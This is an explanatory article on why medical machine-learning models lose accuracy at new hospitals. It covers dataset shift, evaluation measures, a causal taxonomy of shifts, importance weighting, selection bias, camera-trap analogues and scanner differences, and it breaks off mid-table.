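# Why machine-learning models fail at new sites: differences in technology, institutions and populations

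## What goes wrong when a model moves to another hospital

Medical machine-learning models estimate something about a patient, such as a diagnosis or the likely course of a disease, from data that hospitals routinely collect (images, laboratory results, entries in the patient record). Developers usually build such a model with data from one hospital or a few. When another hospital uses the model on its own patients, the predictions often get worse, sometimes slightly and sometimes so badly that the model is useless there. The cause is usually called dataset shift, which means any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) defines a site as a location in time and space, so the same hospital a few years later counts as another site.

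A model for rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic disease in which the immune system inflames the joints, illustrates the problem. In *Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data*, Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues (2019) used the records of 578 patients at a university hospital in San Francisco. Their neural network used up to a year of a patient's history (earlier disease scores, two blood markers of inflammation, medicines, antibodies, age, sex and ethnicity) to forecast whether the disease would be under control at the next visit. They defined control as a score of 10 or less on a 0-to-72 index that combines joint counts with assessments by the physician and the patient.

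On 116 university patients held out of training, the model reached an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the probability that the model correctly ranks a random pair of one controlled and one uncontrolled patient; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 117 patients at the city's safety-net hospital, a public hospital that treats people whatever their means, the AUC was 0.74. The model therefore misranked about 9 in 100 pairs at the first hospital and 26 in 100 at the second. The 95% confidence intervals (0.86 to 0.96 and 0.65 to 0.83) do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Norgeot and colleagues judged 0.74 too low for immediate clinical use.

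Much differed between the two clinics:

| | University hospital | Safety-net hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outpatient record system | Epic | eClinicalWorks |
| Median time between disease scores | 100 days | 180 days |
| Median number of scores per patient | 6 | 4 |
| Patients with a prescription for a biologic medicine | 63.0% | 28.9% |
| White patients | 51.2% | 12.4% |
| Hispanic patients | 16.8% | 36.8% |
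| Mean age | 57 | 60 |

Any of these differences could have hurt the model. The visit interval could have done so through the way the developers handled missing measurements. The network divided each history into 120-day windows, and the developers entered a zero for any window without a measurement, the same value that would indicate excellent health. A patient who comes every 180 days leaves about one window in three empty, so the safety-net patients probably had more of these misleading zeros. This is a guess based on the set-up, and the team did not test it. The clinics also differed in things the records did not capture reliably, such as insurance and social circumstances, and Norgeot and colleagues concluded that the groups were too small to match similar patients across the two hospitals. So nobody knows how much each difference contributed to the drop.

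The safety-net patients may even have been harder for any model to forecast, because each had less history. A model trained from scratch on 125 of them did even worse, with an AUC of 0.62, but that is too small a sample to show much. Updating the university model with the same 125 patients left the AUC at 0.74.

This early, small case shows a larger drop than most. The 2022 review *Radiology artificial intelligence* includes 77 studies whose results on the developers' own data can be compared with results on outside data. Performance fell by 6% on average, and by 10% or less in 60 of the 77. The changes ranged from a 44% loss to a 4% gain. Only 31% of all the studies reviewed included any external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a site that took no part in its training, so these figures come from a minority of teams. Newer results look just as uneven. The review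 *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, from September 2026, lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at an outside hospital, and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on groups of speakers left out of its training.

### Why the usual test misses the problem

Most medical models learn from examples. Developers gather cases that already have a reference label, the answer they treat as correct, such as an expert's reading or a laboratory result. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the labels in one part of the data, the training set. The developers then measure performance on the rest, the test set, which the algorithm did not use.

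Using held-out patients to estimate a model's future error requires assuming that training cases, test cases and future patients are all independent draws from the same probability distribution, P(x, y), where x stands for the inputs and y for the label. The error on held-out patients from hospital A estimates the expected error under P. Hospital B has its own distribution, Q(x, y), which can differ from P in the inputs, in the labels or in the relation between them, and the test set from A contains no information about Q. A larger test set from A narrows the confidence interval for the error at A but doesn't show how the model will perform at B.

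Hospital A's habits are reflected in both its training set and its test set. Suppose its staff order a certain blood test only when they already suspect a disease. Then having had the blood test, whatever its result, predicts the disease in both sets, and a model that relies on this scores well. At a hospital that orders the blood test for everybody, having had it doesn't help predict who has the disease.

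Failure at a new site differs from overfitting, although the two can look similar. An overfitted model relies on patterns that are in the training set only by chance. New patients from the same hospital do not share those patterns, so a held-out test exposes the problem. The patterns that fail at a new site are real at the original one. For example, one model in *A combined model integrating deep learning, radiomics, and clinical ultrasound features* (2025) predicts a gene mutation in thyroid cancer from numerical features of ultrasound images. Its AUC was 0.742 on the training set and 0.721 on the validation set, which shows little sign of overfitting. On external patients, its AUC was 0.518 (confidence interval 0.391 to 0.643), no better than chance.

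Lasko and colleagues think that a noticeable share of reported failures at new sites is unrecognised overfitting, and they also warn about leaks between training and test data. Their example is CheXNet, a well-known model for chest X-rays. Its developers first split the data by image instead of by patient, so images of the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. They corrected the leak, and the model still failed at other sites. Lasko and colleagues expect real differences between sites to account for many failures, but they know of no experiment that measures how much of the trouble comes from these differences and how much from avoidable mistakes.

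A model can perform worse on later data even from the same institution. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict five-year survival from colorectal cancer tissue slides that the Medical University of Graz collected between 1984 and 2007. A conventionally trained model had an AUC of 0.714 on held-out slides from those years and 0.649 on slides from the same institution from 2008 to 2013.

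### What the measures can and cannot show

A model usually outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so nobody has to choose one. This makes it useful for comparing sites, but it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score is lower by the same amount at a new hospital, the AUC stays the same, but the old threshold misses patients it would have flagged at the old hospital.

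AUC cannot detect bad calibration because it measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 30%, about 30 in 100 have the condition. Halving every predicted risk would ruin that agreement but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), a review of models for a cancer of the eye, describes a model by Zabor and colleagues whose AUC was 0.849 internally and 0.861 on outside patients. Its calibration on the outside patients was poor, probably because the populations differed. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the model performed as well on new patients as on the original ones.

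Reference labels bring in another measure, because experts who supply them disagree. Kappa is the agreement between raters beyond what chance would give, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans, each calls 20 of them positive, and they agree on 80. That sounds respectable. But two people who called 20% of scans positive at random would both say "positive" on 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "negative" on 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree on 68% without looking. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

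kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The raw counts make the low figure plausible. The two radiologists agree on only 10 positive scans, which is half of the scans each of them calls positive.

Before a neural network computes its prediction, it turns each input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Norgeot and colleagues plotted the embeddings of their arthritis patients in two dimensions and found that they lay along a curve, with controlled disease towards one end and uncontrolled towards the other. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then reuse, with its embeddings, as the basis for many tasks.

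Broad training can improve a model's results at a new site without fully closing the gap with the original site. Azizi and colleagues tested an early version of this approach, training first on a very large collection of everyday photographs, then on unlabelled medical images, and finally on the task itself. On all six imaging tasks, this gave better results at the new site than conventional training did, but they were still worse than at the original site. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.870 in the United Kingdom, where the labelled training data came from, and 0.725 in the United States, compared with 0.852 and 0.700 under conventional training.

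### Three families of causes

Sites differ in their technology, institutions and populations. Technological differences come from the devices, settings and preparation used to collect patient data. Institutional differences come from the staff and their routines, including how they order tests and how they label, record and code what they see. Population differences are differences between the people themselves, including how common a disease is and how it presents.

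Tests for troponin, a blood protein that signals heart damage, show how a change in technology can make a model fail. Older tests were positive almost only in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive tests are positive in a variety of situations, according to Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues in the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. A model trained on the old results will make errors on the new ones. As an example of an institutional change, Finlayson and colleagues cite insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the time when diagnosis codes switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the next edition of the international classification. In one diagnostic category out of six, the recorded prevalence immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, although people's health had not suddenly changed.

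Azizi and colleagues trained a skin-disease model on photographs from an American tele-dermatology service and tested it on a different population, patients of skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where melanoma and other skin cancers made up far more of the cases. With conventional training, the share of cases in which the model's first three guesses included the right condition fell from 0.900 to 0.738. But the cameras also differed, and the American labels came from a panel of dermatologists while the Australian ones came from biopsies. A move between hospitals tends to change the technology, institution and population at once, so it is hard to identify the causes of a drop in performance from a single before-and-after figure.

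Other authors cut the subject differently. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that opens with a sepsis alert that a Michigan hospital had to switch off during the Covid-19 pandemic, group the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Some examples land in different places:

| Difference | Family | Group in Finlayson and colleagues |
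| --- | --- | --- |
| New scanner or laboratory test | Technological | Technology |
| New diagnosis codes or record software | Institutional | Technology |
| Payment rules that make staff record sepsis more often | Institutional | Behaviour |
| Different ages, ethnic groups or disease rates | Population | Population and setting |
| People seeking tests earlier after a celebrity's diagnosis | Population | Behaviour |
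| Move from a university clinic to a community clinic | Any of the three | Population and setting |

Finlayson and colleagues wrote for clinicians and hospital committees who monitor a running model. Their grouping suits that job, since an IT department will know about both new scanners and new software. It is less useful for explaining why a model fails when it moves between hospitals, because problems with scanners and diagnosis codes need different repairs, so it helps to separate them. The "setting" category is weaker, because attributing a failure to a "new setting" adds little to the fact that the hospital was new. Finlayson and colleagues put the arthritis model in this category, along with a Chinese system for diagnosing cataracts whose accuracy fell from above 98% in a pilot study to below 89% in a trial across several hospitals.

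Technological, institutional and population differences partly overlap. For example, the share of arthritis patients on biologic medicines depends on what doctors prescribe, what insurance pays for and how ill the patients are, and the medicines then change the course of the disease.

Azizi and colleagues adopt the grouping of technology, population and behaviour. For each factor in their six tasks, they mark the shift as present, absent or unknown. Shifts are marked unknown in 1 of 12 entries for technology, 3 of 24 for population and 13 of 24 for behaviour. Datasets usually record the scanner and the country but seldom record staff habits, which probably leads researchers to underrate institutional causes. The survey *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) sorts shifts by imaging modality, scanning protocol, patient population and time, with no separate heading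 for labelling.

### Early history

Computer diagnosis had this problem almost from the start. In *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961), Warner, Toronto and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to congenital heart disease. For each of 33 diagnoses, their program multiplied how common the diagnosis was by the probability of each of the patient's symptoms given that diagnosis, then divided by the sum of these products over all 33. In the first 36 cases, its top diagnosis was right at least as often as that of three experienced cardiologists. Warner and colleagues expected disease frequency and patients' ages to vary between populations, but wrote that the symptom probabilities "should remain constant from one laboratory to the next". Lasko and colleagues recount that the model failed on outside data, and in 1966 Bruce and Yarnall, using data from three sites, attributed the failure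 to differences in those probabilities between sites. In 1973 Alvan Feinstein called probabilistic diagnosis itself fatally flawed, because the accuracy of observations, the prevalence of findings and even their definitions varied from site to site.

Tim de Dombal came to similar doubts after building a system that worked. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported that the system diagnosed 91.8% of 304 patients correctly, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician on each case. Nine years later, in *Geographical variation in disease presentation*, he and two co-authors drew on international surveys that included 6,000 patients with acute abdominal pain. Disease frequencies and the symptoms of each disease varied so much by place that they saw a considerable threat to any automated system. At each hospital that contributed data, probabilities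 pooled from all the hospitals worked much better than those from another site, though not quite as well as the hospital's own.

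## Which part of the data distribution has changed

Identifying a difference between hospitals as one of technology, institution or population helps to decide whom to ask about a failure, but what to do about the model depends on which part of the distribution P(x, y) has changed. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) split that distribution into the steps that produce an image x and a label y from a patient, so that each kind of dataset shift is a change in one step.

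### Does the image cause the label?

The scheme has four variables. X is the image, and Y is the label the model should predict. Z is the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly and the image measures imperfectly. D is the site, with 0 for the training site and 1 for the new one.

An image X causes its label Y if editing the pixels before the label existed could have changed the label. When a radiologist outlines a tumour by hand, for example, painting the tumour's edge further out would move the outline, so predicting the outline from the image is a causal task (predicting an effect from its cause). But retouching a photograph of a mole doesn't change what a pathologist finds in the tissue. The disease causes the mole's appearance, and the biopsy result stands for the disease, so predicting the result from the photograph is an anticausal task (predicting a cause from its effect).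 If the label is instead a dermatologist's verdict by eye ("benign", "suspicious" or "malignant"), predicting it from the same photograph is a causal task.

The two terms come from Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. Their example of an anticausal task is reading handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect doesn't depend on how common each cause is. In a causal task, a change in the mix of images then gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image. In an anticausal task, the assumption implies that P(X|Y), how a disease looks, stays stable, while P(Y|X) changes whenever the disease becomes more or less common. The assumption is less plausible when the mechanism involves human judgement, because a radiologist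 who sees tumours every day may become quicker to call a doubtful spot a tumour.

The direction also affects how much developers can gain from unlabelled scans, which hospitals have in large numbers. In the biopsy task, malignant and benign lesions may form separate clusters, and unlabelled images can help locate the gap between them. In the outlining task, the mix of images carries no information about how radiologists draw the outlines, so Castro and colleagues expect unlabelled scans to help little, except by making the fit somewhat more stable. They present this as theory that still needs testing.

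### The five shifts

In a causal task the data arise in three steps: a patient arrives with some anatomy, the scanner turns it into an image, and somebody labels the image. The joint distribution is the product

P(Z) × P(X|Z) × P(Y|X)

In an anticausal task the disease comes first, it shapes the anatomy, and the scanner records the result:

P(Y) × P(Z|Y) × P(X|Z)

Since P(X|Z) appears in both products, there are five different factors, and Castro and colleagues name a shift for each.

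| Shift | Factor that changes | Task | General name in machine learning | Medical example | Usual family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population shift | P(Z) | Causal | Covariate shift | Patients of different ages | Population |
| Annotation shift | P(Y\|X) | Causal | Concept shift | Senior radiologists label at one hospital, trainees at another | Institutional |
| Prevalence shift | P(Y) | Anticausal | Target shift, also label shift | The disease is more common in one region | Population |
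| Manifestation shift | P(Z\|Y) | Anticausal | Conditional shift | The same disease changes the anatomy differently | Population |
| Acquisition shift | P(X\|Z) | Either | Domain shift | A different scanner or protocol | Technological |

The last column usually holds, but there are exceptions. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes clinics with different policies for referring patients to ultrasound, so that one clinic scans people at a later stage of the disease than another. Sick patients look different in the two sets of images, which makes this a manifestation shift, but the cause is institutional. Prevalence can also differ for reasons unrelated to health, for instance because researchers chose to include equal numbers of sick and healthy people.

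The general names are rough equivalents, and authors use them inconsistently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories (covariate, label, conditional and concept shift) and has no variable for the anatomy. It therefore puts both new scanners and new patient populations under covariate shift, and it lists both again under conditional shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) also treats acquisition shift as a kind of covariate shift.

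Calling a change of scanner covariate shift can mislead, because covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose healthy tissue reads about 50 and tumour about 60 on the scanner at hospital A, and the scanner at hospital B adds 10 to every reading. A reading of 60 then means tumour at A and healthy tissue at B. If the label is a biopsy result, P(Y|X) has changed, although the patients and the disease are the same. In the scheme with Z, the change is in the scanner, and subtracting 10 from B's readings corrects it.

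### What developers can correct

Population shift is the mildest of the five. P(Y|X) is the same at both sites, so a model that has learned it correctly stays correct. However, Schölkopf and colleagues caution that a model fitted to limited data tends to learn a simple rule that works where the training cases are dense, and the new patients may lie outside that region.

Importance weighting is the standard correction. Developers count each training case according to how much more common its kind is at the new site:

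w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

The expected weighted error on training cases then equals the expected error at the new site. This holds only if P(Y|X) is the same in the training data and at the new site, and if the training data include every kind of patient found at the new site, because weighting cannot make up for a missing group.

Suppose 80% of the training patients are under 60, but only 40% of the new hospital's patients are. Younger patients get a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and older ones 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The developers must choose between two simple models:

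| | Error under 60 | Error at 60 and over | Average error, training site | Average error, new site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 5% | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Model B | 12% | 10% | 11.6% | 10.8% |

Without weights, they would pick model A. With weights, its error on the training data is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 20% = 14%, and model B's is 10.8%, so they pick B. To calculate the weights, they need the ages of patients at the new hospital but no labels from it. A more flexible model that made 5% errors on younger patients and 10% on older ones would have the lowest error at both sites, so they would pick it with or without weights. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces this point to Shimodaira, who showed in 2000 that weighting helps when a model can't represent the true relation and wastes data when it can.

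If 800 of 1,000 training patients have a weight of 0.5 and the other 200 have a weight of 3, the weighted sample is equivalent to only 500 equally weighted patients. The usual formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, which here gives 1,000² / 2,000. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses a compromise, raising the weights to a power below 1. A power of 0.5 changes the weights to 0.71 and 1.73, which corrects less of the shift but adds less noise.

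The ratio is harder to estimate for images than for a single number such as age, because a scan has a huge number of pixel values and the ratio has to capture every difference between the sites, including those with no bearing on the disease. Jiao and colleagues first compress the inputs to the features that predict the label, then compute the weights on those features. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets, though they warn that compression can lose information the prediction needs.

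Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found another difficulty: the weights influence a deep network early in training, but the effect fades if the network can separate the classes in its training data. Roughly speaking, once the network gets every training case right, it matters little that some errors would count triple. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a theory of the effect. Some common training techniques restored part of the weights' influence in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but gave no principled way to set its strength. Importance weighting is therefore probably less useful for the large networks that read medical images than its place in textbooks suggests.

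For prevalence shift, the weight is p_new(y) / p_train(y), which depends on the label instead. Developers need an estimate of the disease rate at the new site, perhaps from an epidemiological study. They can also adjust the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule without changing the model itself. For acquisition shift, they usually resample the scans to a common resolution and put the intensities on a common scale, or try more elaborate harmonisation.

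Annotation shift has no comparable remedy. Suppose radiologists at hospital A call a lung nodule suspicious from 6 mm and those at hospital B from 8 mm. The two hospitals' scans could be identical, so B's unlabelled images would not reveal the difference. The developers need labels from B, or at least B's written rule. Under manifestation shift the images do change, but they don't show which patients are sick. If B's scans contain more small nodules, the cancers there may be smaller, or healthy people may have more harmless nodules. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance changed.

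Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that correcting for the wrong shift can do harm. Suppose a model flags 10% of patients at the old hospital and 20% at the new one. If the disease is twice as common at the new hospital, it is right to adjust the model's probabilities for the higher rate. But a brighter scanner could produce the same 20%, and then the adjustment would raise probabilities that are already too high. Harmonising the images doesn't help if the disease rate has really changed. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore built an algorithm to distinguish prevalence shift from changes in the images.

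### A brain tumour model on a new scanner

Castro and colleagues give an example with glioma, a type of brain tumour. A research team scans mostly older patients in an MRI machine with a magnetic field strength of 3 tesla. Radiologists outline each tumour by hand, and developers train a model to draw the outlines. The model is then used clinically on scans from conventional 1.5-tesla machines, with patients of a different age distribution.

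The outlines depend on the pixels, so the task is causal, and only P(Z), P(X|Z) and P(Y|X) can change. P(Z) changes because age affects the size and look of the brain and the mix of tumour types. This is population shift. The different tumour mix is part of it, rather than prevalence shift, because the label is an outline, not a tumour type, so tumour type belongs to the anatomy. There is also acquisition shift, a change in P(X|Z), because the two scanners would produce different images of the same anatomy if one patient were scanned in both on the same day.

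Castro and colleagues do not suppose a change in P(Y|X), but one could occur if the hospital's own radiologists included the swelling around a tumour and the research team left it out. The model would still outline tumours the research team's way, because it learned to reproduce that team's manual outlines, not the tumour's true boundary. Anyone who tested it against the hospital's outlines would then count the difference in convention as an error.

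The scanner and age shifts need separate treatment. Matching the resolution and intensity of the scans corrects part of the scanner difference but not the age difference. To address age, the developers should first check how many younger patients the research data include. If there are some, weighting can increase their influence on a model that is too simple to fit both groups, but if there are none, the team has to collect scans from younger patients.

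### Who gets into the dataset

Training data can also differ from future patients even when both come from the same population. Castro and colleagues treat this sample selection as a separate mechanism. They write S = 1 for people in the dataset, so a model learns from P(X, Y | S = 1) but has to work on P(X, Y). In their skin example, doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels contains too few harmless-looking moles.

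The effect depends on how people are selected for the dataset. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 have a disease and 200 have a harmless shadow on their scans. The shadow is unrelated to the disease, so 20 people have both, 80 have only the disease, 180 have only the shadow and 720 have neither. The table shows how common the disease is in four datasets that researchers could draw from this group.

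| Whom the researchers include | Disease among people with the shadow | Disease among people without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All with the shadow, a random tenth of the others | 20 of 200 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All with the disease, a random tenth of the others | 20 of 38 (53%) | 80 of 152 (53%) |
| All with the shadow or the disease, a random tenth of the others | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 152 (53%) |

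Selection on the image does not change P(Y|X). It resembles population shift if researchers choose people for a feature visible in the image, and acquisition shift if they discard blurred or noisy scans. Selection on the label raises the disease rate equally in both columns, so developers can treat it as prevalence shift. Hospital admission and trial recruitment select on the label, and so do developers when they balance the classes before training.

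Selection on both creates an association that doesn't exist in the population. In the last row, a person without the shadow is about five times as likely to be sick as a person with it, because most people without the shadow got into the dataset by being sick. A model will learn to treat a clear scan as a warning sign. Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes (the shadow and the disease) share one effect (inclusion). A random test set from the same dataset contains the same false association. To remove it, developers need to know how the selection worked, which is often hard to reconstruct for curated benchmark datasets.

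### Limits of the scheme

The scheme defines each shift separately, but protocols, labelling practices and disease patterns can all change together. Abdelsamea and colleagues list finding causal relations that remain stable under such combined changes among the field's open problems.

Even for a single shift, developers can't always tell from the data which type it is. Jones and Glocker point out that opposing causal models can fit the same dataset equally well. Suppose faint shadows are labelled "pneumonia" more often at hospital B than at hospital A. B's radiologists may have a lower threshold for diagnosing pneumonia, or pneumonia may look fainter at B. The images and labels fit both explanations, and developers can decide between them only with outside information, such as the labelling instructions or a laboratory test. Castro and colleagues therefore advise developers to reconstruct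 how a dataset was created before classifying its shifts. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) argues that no correction works against every mechanism and asks publishers of medical datasets to document how they collected and curated the data.

Labels taken from radiology reports don't fit either direction well. A report seems to be a reading of the image, which would make the task causal, but the radiologist may also have known the patient's blood results, which reflect the disease directly. Editing the pixels would change only some of these labels, and the share would vary with how much each hospital's radiologists know about their patients. Jones and Glocker also describe a case in which a language model extracts the labels from reports better in one language than in another, so labels can differ between sites even if their radiologists agree.

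### The same shifts in wildlife cameras

The same problem occurs outside medicine. Ecologists monitor animals with camera traps, which take a picture when they sense heat or movement, and use models to identify the species. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) studied images from twenty such cameras and found that models did poorly at locations absent from their training data. One reason is that a fixed camera repeatedly photographs the same background, which models learn to use. Testing on held-out images from the same cameras therefore overstates accuracy at new locations, as *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) explains, just as testing on held-out patients from a single hospital does. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) recommends testing a model at unseen sites before anyone relies on it.

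If Z stands for the real scene in front of the camera, all five shifts carry over:

| Shift | Example from camera traps |
| --- | --- |
| Population shift | Different vegetation and backgrounds |
| Annotation shift | One expert writes "unknown" where another writes "sika deer" |
| Prevalence shift | Raccoon dogs dominate in one region, deer and wild boar in another |
| Manifestation shift | The same deer has a spotted coat in summer and a plain one in winter |
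| Acquisition shift | Colour pictures by day and infrared by night, or photographs and video |

This is strictly a causal task under the pixel-editing test, because experts name the animal by looking at the picture. But when the animal is clearly visible, their label nearly always matches the real species, which caused the picture, so the anticausal shifts also apply.

Sample selection occurs too, since the camera records only what triggers it. According to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), up to 70% of the photographs at a location may show no animal, because something such as wind in the trees set off the sensor. The mix of species also differs from camera to camera. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test problems for distribution shift, reports this for its images of 182 species from 323 camera traps. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species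 Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 fixed cameras for at least six months each and found that species frequencies and backgrounds changed together over time, even at a single camera. A foundation model for biology, without any training on the individual cameras, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of them but reached only 50% to 80% at another 162.

*SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,642 animal images from three regions of Japan to try to separate some of these shifts. Two experts independently labelled the same 1,000 images. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.687 over all categories but 0.900 on the images where both named a species. They disagreed mainly about when to give up on naming a species. In 50 of their 223 disagreements, for example, the first expert wrote "unknown" and the second wrote "sika deer".

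Inoshita and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on a foundation model's embeddings from two regions and tested it on the third. Accuracy was 0.839 in Mie, 0.816 in Shizuoka and 0.593 in Wakayama. Mie supplied photographs and the other two regions video, so the researchers repeated the test with video alone. Accuracy was still much lower in Wakayama, at 0.531 against 0.836 in Shizuoka. The change from photographs to video therefore can't explain the whole gap, though the comparison is not quite fair, because Shizuoka supplied fewer than half as many training images as Wakayama. Within Wakayama, where all the data came from video, accuracy was 0.661 at one woodland camera and 0.472 at a camera in a field. The species mix and the background both differ between the two sites, so the gap could come from prevalence shift, population shift or both.

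## Scanners, imaging protocols and tissue preparation

Acquisition shift is easier to isolate than the other four because researchers can measure the same patient or the same piece of tissue on several devices. If the patient hasn't changed in between, any difference comes from the equipment, its settings or measurement noise.

### How equipment changes the measurement

In an MRI scanner, a radio pulse tips the magnetisation of the body's hydrogen nuclei, and a coil records their signal while they recover. Tissues differ in two recovery times: T1 describes how fast the magnetisation returns to its original direction, and T2 how fast the signal fades. The operator sets the repetition time (TR, the interval between pulses), the echo time (TE, the delay between a pulse and the recording) and the flip angle (how far the pulse tips the magnetisation). In a basic spin-echo scan with a flip angle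 of 90 degrees, the brightness of a spot is roughly

brightness = hydrogen density × (1 − e^(−TR/T1)) × e^(−TE/T2)

Suppose two tissues have the same hydrogen density, set to 1. Tissue 1 has a T1 of 800 ms and a T2 of 80 ms, and tissue 2 has a T1 of 1,200 ms and a T2 of 100 ms.

| TR and TE (milliseconds) | Brightness of tissue 1 | Brightness of tissue 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 and 10 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
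| 700 and 10 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 and 100 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With the longest times, tissue 2 becomes brighter than tissue 1. Radiologists order both kinds of image and label them, so developers seldom confuse them. A TR of 700 instead of 500 is easier to overlook. It makes tissue 1 about 25% brighter and tissue 2 about 30% brighter, so dividing the whole image by one number can't correct the change.

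Scanner settings commonly differ between sites. *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues, 2019) lists the settings for brain-activity scans at nine Japanese sites. All nine had 3-tesla magnets, but repetition time ranged from 2,000 to 2,700 milliseconds and echo time from 27 to 31 milliseconds, and the flip angle was 80 degrees at some sites and 90 at others. Scanner manufacturers also process the images with software whose workings they don't disclose.

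CT is more uniform, because its values sit on a calibrated scale. The scanner measures how strongly each spot weakens X-rays (its attenuation, μ) and expresses this relative to water and air:

CT value = 1,000 × (μ − μ_water) / (μ_water − μ_air)

On any properly calibrated CT scanner, water measures 0 Hounsfield units and air −1,000. Slice thickness, pixel size and radiation dose can still differ, and they change the noise and sharpness of the image.

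An ordinary X-ray image has no standard scale for its pixel values. It records the rays that pass through the body, and their intensity falls exponentially with the attenuation and thickness of everything in their path. Attenuation depends on the beam's energy, so the same chest looks different when the beam's spectrum changes. Changes in dose or angle also alter the image. The manufacturer's software then adjusts the contrast.

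Microscope slides differ between laboratories even before they are scanned. A laboratory preserves the tissue, cuts a very thin section and usually stains it with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. A thicker section holds more stain and looks darker. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) lists laboratory differences in preservation, section thickness, staining procedure and reagent batch, and scanner differences in colour response, resolution, compression and image processing.

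Devices that don't produce images have the same problem. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage through electrodes on the skin, in a format that hospitals have largely standardised. In *The Necessity of Multiple Data Sources for ECG-Based Machine Learning Models*, Plagwitz, Vogelsang and colleagues (2023) used three public collections of ten-second, twelve-channel ECGs with the same sampling rate. One collection came from Schiller devices, another came from General Electric (GE) devices, and the third has little documentation. They divided each recording by its largest value to remove differences in scale, and matched the patients for age and sex. They then trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other two.

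Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was 0.80 on held-out recordings from the training collection and 0.76 on recordings from the other collections. Balanced accuracy for recognising the patient's sex fell by 0.08. The collections also differ in who labelled them and which patients they contain, so the devices may explain only part of these drops.

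### Results on another manufacturer's scanner

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, compared MRI, CT and X-ray using the same experimental design. They split each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on each part and tested it on held-out patients from both parts. They repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the average AUCs for the 13 comparisons they report.

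| Images | Trained on | AUC, same manufacturer | AUC, other manufacturer | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT, kidney | Other than Siemens | 0.819 | 0.763 | −0.056 |
| CT, lung nodules | GE | 0.932 | 0.900 | −0.032 |
| CT, lung nodules | Other than GE | 0.943 | 0.895 | −0.048 |
| CT, head and neck | GE | 0.942 | 0.924 | −0.018 |
| CT, head and neck | Other than GE | 0.943 | 0.928 | −0.015 |
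| CT, throat | GE | 0.749 | 0.751 | +0.002 |
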